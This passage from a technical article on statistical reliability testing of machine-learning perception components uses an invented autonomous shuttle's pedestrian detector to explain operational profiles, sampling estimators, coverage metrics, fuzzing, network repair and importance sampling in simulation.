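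The classes should be narrow enough for the failure rate to be about the same throughout each one. This adapts a rule for ordinary software, that all inputs in a class should give the same test result. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, illustrate the rule with a car's brakes. If 0 to 5 km/h is one class, a test at 3.1 km/h should have the same result as one at 4.9 km/h. They admit that testers can hardly achieve this for a learned system but argue that a rough profile is better than none. That is reasonable when the alternative is combinatorial testing, which tries combinations of conditions about equally often. Half the shuttle's tests would then be at night, and it would appear to fail 2.75 times per 10,000 encounters on either campus.

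Finally, the team should compare the model with field data by counting how often each class and each important pair of classes occurs. The shuttle's own records are good enough to estimate the night share, but they omit anyone the detector missed, so someone should also count people at the crossings. The profile may change once the shuttle is running, for example if people learn that it stops and start walking out in front of it.

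### Deciding when to stop testing

Wiesbrock also provides a rule for ending a test. The tester chooses *p₀*, the highest acceptable failure probability, and *p*, the lower probability that the system is expected to have, such as half of *p₀*. The number of tests is

n ≥ (z₁₋α · √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

In this formula, *α* is the accepted chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and *β* is the accepted chance of passing one that is at the limit. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. If the shuttle team accepts a 20% chance of rejecting a shuttle twice as good as the target and a 5% chance of passing one at the limit, it needs about 200,000 encounters. The shortest failure-free test needs only about a seventh as many, but a shuttle this good would pass it only 22% of the time.

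A simpler version sets the number of tests from the observed failure rate *p̂* and a chosen margin of error *d*:

n ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ / d)² · p̂

The system passes if *p̂* is below *p₀* − *d*. If testers observe no failures, both *p̂* and the required number of tests are zero, so this version is unsuitable for a shuttle that should almost never fail.

The team can reuse old tests for a different mix of conditions by multiplying each class's results by its share of real use and dividing by its share of the tests. This works only if the tests include every class that occurs in real use. Reweighting also widens the margin of error. For a failure-free test, the upper limit on the failure rate can rise by the same factor as the class whose share grows most. If the shuttle passes a test with 10% of encounters at night, the result supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 on that campus but only 4 in 10,000 at a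 site where 40% of encounters are at night.

### Estimating a failure rate from few labels

Running a detector on 100,000 recordings is cheap, but paying people to label them all may not be. The team might therefore collect recordings that match the operational profile and label only some of them. Let *zᵢ* be 1 if recording *i* shows a failure and 0 if it does not. With simple random sampling, every recording is equally likely to be chosen, and the estimated failure rate is the share of failures among the *n* labelled recordings:

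θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ zᵢ

With stratified sampling, the team divides the *N* recordings into groups called strata, such as day and night, and labels a random sample from each. If stratum *j* contains *Nⱼ* recordings, and the team labels *nⱼ* of them and finds *sⱼ* failures, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ (Nⱼ / N) · (sⱼ / nⱼ)

The weights *Nⱼ*/*N* restore the real proportions, so the team can label extra night recordings without distorting the result. The most precise split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each stratum labels in proportion to *Nⱼ* · √(*θⱼ*(1 − *θⱼ*)), where *θⱼ* is its failure rate. The team would have to guess these rates from earlier tests. On the campus where 10% of encounters happen at night, Neyman allocation assigns 26% of the labels to night recordings and achieves the same precision with 22% fewer labels. If the team instead gave night recordings 10% of the labels, stratifying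 would save almost no labels, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from chance within each stratum.

A third method favours recordings on which the network seems unsure. The team draws recording *i* with probability *πᵢ*, which might be proportional to 1 minus the network's confidence, and corrects for this in the estimate:

θ̂ = (1 / (n · N)) · Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

A failure that was five times as likely to be drawn counts a fifth as much. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeated samples, as long as every recording that might be a failure has some chance of being drawn.

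Consider an invented set of 1,000 recordings with 10 failures, a rate of 1%. The network is unsure about 100 recordings, which include 8 of the failures, and confident about the other 900, which include 2. The team labels 100 draws:

| How much likelier an unsure recording is to be drawn | Failures found on average | Weight of a confident failure | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
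| Equally likely | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 points |
| 9 times | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 points |
| 99 times | 7.4 | 10.8 | 1.5 points |
| 99 times, but half of all draws are random | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 points |

Favouring recordings the model is unsure about by 99 to 1 finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate of the failure rate. About 98% of such samples contain no confident failure, and their estimates average 0.8%. In the rest, one confident failure raises the estimate by 10.8 percentage points. Mixing in random draws, which is called defensive sampling, prevents this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to estimate how often language models make rare errors.

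### What the experiments found

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, a method meant to estimate a network's accuracy in use while finding many mispredictions. It starts with a random input, then favours inputs whose scores suggest an error but still draws some at random. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared it with seven other methods. With 200 labels on handwritten digits, DeepEST found 80.5 mispredictions on average, against 14.6 for random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were worse. Sampling inputs in proportion to the network's uncertainty, with the correction above, found 69.8 and estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did.

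Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on 17 models that classify program code. They added methods from survey statistics, including KCenterHT, which forms strata spread across the range of a risk score and samples at random within each. The results for 200 labels, using the model's confidence as the score, were:

| Task | Random sampling: error, failures found | KCenterHT: error, failures found | DeepEST: error, failures found |
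|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicated code | 2.5 points, 41 | 1.9 points, 42 | 5.6 points, 76 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 3.4 points, 77 | 3.1 points, 76 | 8.5 points, 95 |
| Predicting technical debt | 3.4 points, 80 | 2.8 points, 80 | 8.2 points, 102 |

Random sampling would need roughly 20% to 70% more labels to match KCenterHT's precision. DeepEST is better for finding errors to repair, but its estimates are poor evidence for a failure-rate claim.

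The savings can be much larger when errors are rare. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a digit classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time. With 100 labels, stratified sampling was no better than random sampling. Uncertainty-weighted sampling was 7.8 times as efficient, meaning its 100 labels were worth about 780 random ones, and weighting within strata was 9 times as efficient. On a breast cancer dataset, weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but weighting within strata was 1.65 times as efficient. The researchers tried various strata and degrees of weighting and reported representative results, so a team that must choose its settings in advance may save less.

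In active testing, testers use the labels they already have to choose what to label next. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested one such method, adaptive importance sampling. On the digits, it was 10.3 times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels and 12.8 times as efficient with 1,400. On the breast cancer data with 50 labels, it was only 1.22 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 1.65 times for their fixed combination, probably because it had little to learn from with so few labels.

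Prediction-powered inference uses an automatic judge on every recording and human labels on a random sample to correct it. If *fᵢ* is the judge's verdict, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (zᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose the judge marks 3% of 10,000 recordings as failures. In a random sample of 500, it marks 16 as failures, while people find 11. The correction is −5/500, or −1 percentage point, which lowers the estimate from 3% to 2%. If the judge and the people disagree on 7 of the 500 recordings, this estimate is about as precise as one from 700 human labels alone. But if the shuttle's failure rate is at its limit, a judge with one false alarm per 1,000 recordings would be wrong ten times as often as the shuttle fails. This simple form of the method would then need about ten times as many labels as a direct count.

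All of these methods reduce the amount of labelling, but the team must still record as many encounters. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 recordings has a 37% chance of containing no failures, however well the team chooses which ones to label. The detector may also be confident when it makes its worst errors, such as missing a person in a dark coat. Choosing recordings by uncertainty score would make the team less likely to label those errors.

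### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, estimate reliability in each and then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. They tested the method on an object detector and street images labelled by weather and time of day. Each person in an image counted as one trial:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
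|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so the calculation for fog at dawn or dusk is 6/24. The detector missed the only truck it encountered on a foggy night, which gives an estimated success rate of 1/3 instead of zero. This adjustment avoids extreme conclusions from tiny samples, but it is too crude for the shuttle, because a situation would need about 10,000 encounters without a failure before its estimated failure rate fell to 1 in 10,000.

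The weighted average was 65%, the same as the figure for all images, because Herd and colleagues took the weights from the same images. The average would change for a foggier city. The method's main benefit is that it shows where there is little evidence, so an engineer could collect more foggy images or keep the vehicle parked in fog.

Mislabelled weather can undo that benefit. If 1% of the clear daytime observations were mislabelled as foggy, the 25% estimate would rise to about 50%. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, nearly twice the number of encounters in the shuttle's shortest test.

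### Correlated images, unlisted conditions and empty strata

If the shuttle team films 200 encounters for five seconds each at 30 images per second, it has 30,000 images but far fewer independent tests. For groups of *m* images with correlation *ρ*, the number of independent tests is roughly the number of images divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*. With *m* = 150 and *ρ* = 0.9, the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 220 independent tests. Even with no misses, they support an upper limit on the miss rate no lower than about 1 in 70.

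Whole encounters can be correlated too, for example when the same student crosses in the same dark coat every evening, or when all the foggy recordings come from one morning. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when test items are related. They help when there are many clusters, but they can't show how much results vary between foggy mornings if all the recordings come from one.

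A profile also gives zero probability to anything nobody thought to list, so no test will include it. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves something missing from the list, such as a person in a carnival costume, and the shuttle fails in a tenth of these. These failures alone would amount to 1 per 10,000 encounters, which is the whole target. As Herd and colleagues acknowledge, an average over listed situations leaves out those that nobody has imagined or met. The team can roughly estimate how often new kinds of encounter will occur from the combinations that appear only once in its field data. If 15 of 5,000 recorded encounters are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 15/5,000, or 0.3%. This estimate covers only differences that the people describing the encounters notice.

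The stratified formula gives any stratum without failures a failure rate of zero, however few tests it contains. Suppose rainy nights make up 2% of encounters and so account for 600 of the 30,000 tests. If none of the 600 fails, the true failure rate on rainy nights could still be as high as 3/600, or 50 per 10,000. Rainy nights would then contribute 1 failure per 10,000 encounters overall, which is again the whole target. The same limit applies to every such stratum that the team tests in proportion to real use, so adding up the separate limits for eight strata would give 8 per 10,000.

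If none of the 30,000 tests fails, the combined result still supports the original claim, because if every stratum's failure rate were at its upper limit, the tests would almost certainly have revealed a failure. But the result is weak evidence about the failure rate on rainy nights, or on a campus that has more of them. With 6,000 failure-free tests on rainy nights instead of 600, the most that rainy nights could plausibly add to the overall failure rate would fall from 1 per 10,000 to 0.1 per 10,000.

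## Searching for failures and repairing the model

Random samples of real use contain few failures. If the invented shuttle fails exactly as often as its limit allows, 30,000 encounters will contain about three failures, and each might have a different cause. Testers therefore also deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. Frankl and colleagues called this debug testing, and Zhao and colleagues call it directed testing. The share of these tests that fail depends on how hard the testers searched, so it is not a failure rate. Directed testing helps the shuttle's claim only if the resulting repairs make braking failures rarer in real use.

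### Neuron coverage

Some safety standards require code coverage. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 requires tests to execute the statements in the least critical components, and it sets a stricter requirement for the conditions behind each decision in the most critical ones (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, 2020).

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the neural networks they tested, a single random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input *x* in the test set *T*:

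NC = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Neuron coverage is the share of all neurons, *N*, that the test inputs activate above a chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. The same input activates four of them at a threshold of 0, for 67% coverage, but only one at a threshold of 0.75, for 17% coverage.

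DeepXplore searches for errors and coverage together. It needs at least two networks trained for the same job and a starting image on which they agree, such as a photograph that both classify as a car. It then changes the image in small steps to increase

(network A's score for "car") − (network B's score for "car") + λ · (output of a neuron not yet activated)

where *λ* sets how much coverage counts. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If the networks end up disagreeing, at least one of them must be wrong. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks this way, at about one per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

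Finding these errors does not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such successes to the other half of the search, which pushes images towards being misclassified. Images altered to fool a network, known as adversarial examples, turn up in nearly every region that a coverage measure defines, so a search aimed at them will succeed with or without coverage. Yan and colleagues found a coverage-driven method less effective than one that simply followed the network's gradient, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed up their work.

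Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether higher neuron coverage exposes more failures. They modified two standard methods of fooling networks so that the altered images would also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, while 33 showed a negative one. Images in test sets with higher coverage also tended to be less natural. The experiment counted only adversarial examples as defects, so it provides little evidence about errors on ordinary photographs.

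Later measures are more refined, but they have similar problems. Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the result by up to 10%.

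The choice of coverage measure may not matter much. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used seven coverage measures to guide searches on four image collections. The slowest search took over 52 hours on average and the fastest about two, yet the failures they found were about equally useful for retraining.

The shuttle team might learn from low coverage that its test images are too similar, but it can't use high coverage to support the failure-rate claim, because coverage doesn't measure how often each kind of encounter occurs. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to coverage of driving scenarios, since even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown.

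### Searching with feedback

Vekariya and colleagues searched for failures by fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters inputs to find ones that cause errors. Each search starts with images that the network classifies correctly, applies effects such as fog, rain, blur or a change in brightness, and keeps the altered images that the network misclassifies. The share of starting images that led to failures depended heavily on how the program chose them. TensorFuzz found failures from only 7% of the available images because it kept returning to the same few. DeepHunter found failures from 65%, and the researchers' own method, which spreads its attempts more evenly, found them from 78%.

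A search for driving failures alters whole scenarios. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that creates a batch of scenarios, runs them in a simulator and checks each for failures. It also scores each scenario by how close it came to a failure, using measures such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The tool keeps the most promising scenarios, changes their routes, timing or weather, and repeats the process.

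If the shuttle stops 3.2, 2.6 and 1.4 metres from a simulated pedestrian in three encounters, the program keeps the two closest encounters and varies them, perhaps by making the pedestrian step out a little later or walk a little faster. After several rounds, the shuttle may stop less than a metre away, which counts as a braking failure. The program uses stopping distance as a score because pass or fail results alone would not guide the search until it had found its first failure.

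*Drivora* works with 12 driving systems and has revealed some failures that testers might not think to stage. In one, a system stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another, three automated vehicles blocked each other. These are demonstrations, and Cheng and colleagues have not yet compared search methods systematically.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) propose organising the search by type of defect, such as sensitivity to noise or combinations of conditions missing from the test data. Testers collect inputs aimed at one type and check whether the component's measured performance falls. A fall reveals a weakness, and the testers then move on to another type. Performance fell in both of their case studies, one on recognising stop signs and the other on finding railway tracks. They warn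 that a tool which fills gaps automatically may ask for absurd combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

### Counting distinct failures with feature maps

A successful search tends to keep finding the same failure. Once it finds a case where the shuttle misses a person crouching at dusk, small changes to that case can produce hundreds more failures, so the total is a poor measure of how many distinct weaknesses the detector has.

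A feature map sorts test inputs by properties people can understand. *DeepHyperion* (2021), by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, builds one during the search. For handwritten digits, the properties include how bold and how slanted the digit is. Each cell in the map covers a range of values for each property. The program alters an existing input, measures the new input's properties and finds the matching cell. It keeps the new input if the cell is empty or if the new input is closer to causing a failure than the one already there. This favours reaching new cells over collecting more failures in an old one.

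An invented map of 1,000 simulated braking failures might look like this:

| Light | Standing | Crouching | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Dusk | 0 | 940 | 11 |
| Street lamps | 1 | 38 | 0 |
| Unlit road | 3 | 0 | not reached |

The failures fall into seven cells, and one cell contains 94% of them. The map also distinguishes the cells where the search found no failures from the one it never reached. However, the number of cells may not match the number of faults. A shortage of crouching people in the training images could explain the whole middle column, and the cell with 940 failures might combine two problems, one with dark coats and one with bicycles. The team would need to add clothing to the map to separate those two problems.

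Filling every cell does not guarantee thorough testing either. Kim and colleagues applied a related method, which groups images by similarity, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The method produced 40 groups, so 40 images were enough to cover them all. A network could classify all 40 correctly and still have an error rate of several per cent.

### Invalid images and changed labels

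A generated image is a useful test only if people can recognise what it shows and the tester knows the right answer. Most generators change an image with a known label and reuse that label for the result. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked with 220 people whether the original label still applied. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every starting image showed either a 5 or a pizza, and the generators changed it until a network classified it differently. Two people then judged each result.

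In the table, "recognisable" means that both people could assign the image to a category. "Label kept" is the share of recognisable images that still showed the original 5 or pizza.

| Generator and method | Digits: recognisable, label kept | House numbers: recognisable, label kept | ImageNet: recognisable, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (lighting and patches) | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
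| DLFuzz (slight noise) | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad (generative network) | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (generative network) | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus (edits to the digit's outline) | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

The figures leave out images on which the two people disagreed about validity, including about a quarter of the house numbers. Sinvad produced 100 house numbers that the network supposedly got wrong. The two people agreed about 74 and recognised 67, but only about 6 still showed the original digit, a 5. In most of the others, Sinvad had turned the 5 into another digit, so the network may well have been right.

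Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks. Both use a network that compresses and then rebuilds each image, and both reject images that are rebuilt badly, since these are unlike the training data. The checks matched human judgments 78% of the time. They accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, because they reject only unfamiliar images and a convincing picture of the wrong digit looks familiar. The shuttle team would need people to check its generated failures and discard those in which the pedestrian has turned into a bush.

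The newest generators edit photographs according to written instructions, which gives testers more control. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) used one to test a network trained on simulated driving. One requirement was that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. The editing model took images on which the network behaved correctly and changed only the other vehicle's colour or type. The network failed on 39.7% of the images with a green vehicle, 11.3% of those with a blue one and 10.5% of those with a truck. A developer can act on these results more easily than on unexplained failures, for instance by adding green vehicles to the training images.

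Across three sets of images, a mostly automatic check found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the condition in the requirement, and 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. If all the unsuitable images were among the failures, they would account for about two-fifths of the failures. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers inspected images from the worst-scoring group and found that the check had wrongly rejected suitable ones. However, because the check was mostly automatic, the 93.4% is less reliable than a figure based on human judgements.

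### Real faults and artificial ones

Once the team has confirmed that a failure is real, it has to find a cause. Humbatova and colleagues based their taxonomy of faults on 1,059 items about three popular deep-learning frameworks, along with their interviews. They then surveyed another 21 developers, and at least half of these had met the faults in 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about. The taxonomy has five main branches:

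- **Model:** an unsuitable architecture, or a layer with the wrong type or size.
- **Tensors and inputs:** data in the wrong shape, type or format.
- **Training:** poor or unbalanced data, wrong labels, faulty preprocessing, an unsuitable loss or learning rate.
- **GPU usage:** mistakes in using graphics processors, which do most of the calculation.
- **API:** incorrect use of a framework's functions.

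Many faults involving data shapes or graphics processors stop the program, so developers notice them quickly. Training faults are harder to notice because they often produce a network that works, but slightly worse than it should. If someone sets the learning rate too high when training the shuttle's detector, the detector may still find most people.

*DeepCrime* (2021), a tool by Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, recreates such mistakes to check whether tests detect them. It can insert a fault in 24 ways before training, such as removing some of the data, changing labels or altering the learning rate. The model trained with the fault is called a mutant. The tool trains the original and the faulty version several times each, and counts the mutant as killed only if the two groups' test results differ by more than chance would explain and by enough to matter.

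Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to create 101 mutants of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary test images killed 44 of them. A set of images altered to be harder without changing the original network's answers killed 46. A tester cannot tell from these counts how many of the surviving mutants reveal gaps in the tests and how many contain faults that do little harm.

### Repairing a network

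Developers usually repair a neural network by changing its training data or how it is trained, then training it again. If a detector misses certain people, they can add pictures of such people, correct wrong labels, or make errors on those pictures count more in the loss. If the detector performs badly on everything, they may change the learning rate, the architecture or the length of training.

Researchers compare repair methods by starting with a good network, inserting a fault and measuring how much of the lost performance each method recovers. If *M* is a measure such as accuracy, the improvement rate is

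IR = (M_repaired − M_faulty) / (M_original − M_faulty)

Suppose a fault lowers a detector's accuracy from 98% to 90%, and a repair raises it to 96%. The repair recovers 6 of the 8 lost percentage points, so the improvement rate is 75%. The rate is negative if the repair lowers accuracy further, and above 100% if the repaired network is more accurate than the original.

Specialised repair tools have not done well by this measure. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) compared several of them with a random search, which tries different settings and keeps the best result. The random search matched the specialised tools and sometimes beat them, but none of the methods repaired the larger and more complicated models. Until better tools exist, the shuttle team has little reason to prefer a complicated method to a random search given the same computing time.

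The improvement rate also has limited use outside experiments because it needs a good original for comparison. The shuttle team has no such original if the weakness has been there from the start.

### Whether finding failures lowers the failure rate

Zhao and colleagues adapted a 1998 model by Frankl and colleagues to automated vehicles. In the model's simplest form, all failures come from a single failure region, a set of scenarios that one repair would fix. A randomly chosen scenario falls in this region with probability *q*. If any of *t* tests reveals the region, developers remove it and the failure rate drops to zero; otherwise the rate stays at *q*.

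Random operational tests all miss the region with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ. If each directed test finds it with probability *d*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᵗ. The expected failure rates after testing are therefore

operational: q · (1 − q)ᵗ  directed: q · (1 − d)ᵗ

Directed testing does better only if *d* is greater than *q*. For a shuttle with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a budget of 10,000 tests, the results are:

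| Kind of testing | Chance that one test finds the region | Chance that all tests miss it | Expected failures per 10,000 encounters after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.37 |
| Directed, well aimed | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Directed, badly aimed | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.90 |

Even a carefully designed test plan can run too few tests where the failures are. Suppose the team divides the operational design domain into 50 types of encounter and runs 200 tests of each. The shuttle's failures all occur in one common type, which makes up 20% of real encounters, and it fails in 1 of every 2,000 of these. The 200 tests of that type would probably miss the problem, and the expected failure rate after repairs would be 0.90 per 10,000 encounters. The same number of operational tests would include about 2,000 encounters of this type and reduce the expected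 rate to 0.37.

If the failures instead occur in a type that makes up only 0.2% of encounters, and the shuttle fails in 1 of every 20 of these, the overall failure rate is the same. But 200 directed tests of this type would almost certainly reveal the problem, while operational testing would include only about 20 such encounters. Directed testing is better here when the dangerous type makes up less than 2% of real encounters, because it makes up 2% of the directed tests.

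When a model has many failure regions, it also matters how often the regions that testers find cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

The model also keeps the assumption that a repair causes no new failures, which is doubtful for a retrained network. Suppose that one in five retrainings of the shuttle's detector creates a new weakness that causes 5 braking failures per 10,000 encounters. On average, each repair then adds 1 failure per 10,000 encounters, as many as it removes. All three kinds of testing in the table would end with an expected rate of 1 per 10,000, so finding and repairing the original weakness would not reduce the expected failure rate.

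Vekariya and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that such side effects can be large. They retrained their networks on the failures that fuzzing had found, then tested them on other generated images and on the ordinary test images:

| Images | Accuracy on generated images before retraining | After retraining | Change on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.7% | 89.4% | less than 1 point lower |
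| House numbers | 7.1% | 68.6% | less than 1 point lower |
| Traffic signs | 1.1% | 77.9% | 2.0 to 3.1 points lower |
| CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 0.4% | 85.4% | about 3.6 points higher |

For the traffic signs, retraining raised the error rate on the original images from 0.31% to between 2.3% and 3.4%, which is 7 to 11 times as many errors. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that retraining did not harm performance on those images. The error rate could rise even more on entirely new photographs, because the images used for retraining were altered copies of images from the same test set.

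The retrained network would make fewer errors overall than the original only if signs like the generated ones made up more than about 2.5% to 4% of all signs encountered in use. The original network got nearly all of the generated images wrong, so at that frequency its error rate in use would be about 3% or more, ten times its error rate on the ordinary test images. Retraining would therefore increase errors unless the roads are that much harder than the test set.

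The variety of the retraining images also matters. Retraining on failures that TensorFuzz generated from a narrow range of starting images lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 21 points, and by 43 points on CIFAR-100. A shuttle team that retrained its detector on 940 versions of one crouching person would risk a similar loss. It should add varied examples and compare the old and new detectors on a random sample of real encounters as well as on the failures that prompted the repair. A sample of 3,000 encounters could reveal a sharp rise in mispredictions, but it would be far too small to show whether braking failures had risen from 1 to 2 per 10,000.

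## Using simulation to reach rare events

Each time the team retrains the hypothetical shuttle's detector, it has to repeat tens of thousands of encounters, nearly all of them uneventful. A driving simulator can run these on many computers at once without putting anyone at risk. It tracks the position of every vehicle and person. Many times a second, it generates the image that the shuttle's camera would record, passes it to the shuttle's software, and uses the resulting steering and braking commands to calculate the shuttle's next position. The team can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van a thousand times, changing only the child's speed.

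These results support a claim about the road only if each kind of encounter is weighted by its frequency in real use and the shuttle fails in simulation about as often as it would in the same encounters on the road. If people are easier to see in the simulator than they really are, correct weights cannot fix the resulting error. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises researchers who report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

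### Importance sampling

Let *P(x)* be the probability of encounter *x* in real use, and *q(x)* its probability in the test. As before, *I(x)* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* leaves the failure rate unchanged:

θ = Σ I(x) · P(x) = Σ I(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · q(x)

The last expression is the average of *I(x)* · *P(x)*/*q(x)* over encounters drawn with the test's probabilities. The team can therefore draw *n* encounters from *q* and calculate

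θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · W(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

This is importance sampling, the method described earlier for choosing which recordings to label, used here to choose which encounters to simulate.

Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The shuttle fails in 5% of these and never in any others, so its true failure rate is 0.5 per 10,000 encounters. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters would include about ten running children and probably no failures. If the team makes running children 100 times as common, the same simulation includes about 1,000 of them and about 50 failures. To correct for the change, each failure counts as one hundredth of a failure, which gives an estimate of 0.5 per 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce 50 failures.

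### When the sampling distribution is wrong

As with labelling, the test must leave out no kind of failure, and a poor choice of *q* can make the estimate very unstable. Suppose the shuttle also fails in 5% of encounters with people kneeling to tie a shoelace, and these too make up 1 in 1,000 encounters. The true failure rate is now 1 per 10,000. The table compares three ways to choose 10,000 simulated encounters:

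| Share with running children | Share with kneeling people | Weight of each failure | Failures found on average | Typical error, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 for both | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.01 for both | 100 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.002 for children, 10 for kneeling people | 250 | 2.2 |

A team that worried only about children might choose the mix in the last row, which finds the most failures but, as in the labelling example, gives the worst estimate. About 95% of the time, the simulation would include no failure with a kneeling person. The team would then estimate 0.5 failures per 10,000, half the true rate, and calculate a typical error of only 0.03, because its results would contain no sign of the missing failures. The rest of the time, at least one such failure would occur and raise the estimate to 10.5 or more. Defensive sampling helps here too, because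 no weight can exceed 2 if half of the encounters come from the ordinary mix.

Choosing *q* is harder for a whole drive, because every vehicle makes a new move many times a second and the weight is the product of the ratios for all the moves. If a test makes each of 100 moves 10% more likely than in real traffic, the weights can differ by a factor of nearly 14,000. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan et al., 2021) avoids this problem by making only a few dangerous moves more likely and leaving most traffic unchanged.

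Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. A moving shuttle that comes within a metre of someone, which counts as a braking failure, must first come within 3 metres and then within 2. If it comes within 3 metres in 1 of 20 encounters, within 2 metres in 1 of 20 of those, and within a metre in 1 of 25 of those, the failure rate is 1/20 · 1/20 · 1/25, or 1 in 10,000. Each of these larger probabilities can be estimated from far fewer simulator runs, with each later stage starting from encounters that reached the one before. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed already use similar methods but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many parameters.

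### Accelerated tests of driving systems

Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in 2018, looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. At each moment of a simulated drive, a learning program can add an error to the position that the vehicle's sensors report for another road user. The program loses points for using unlikely errors and for ending a drive without a crash. Over many drives, it learns to cause crashes with the most plausible errors it can find.

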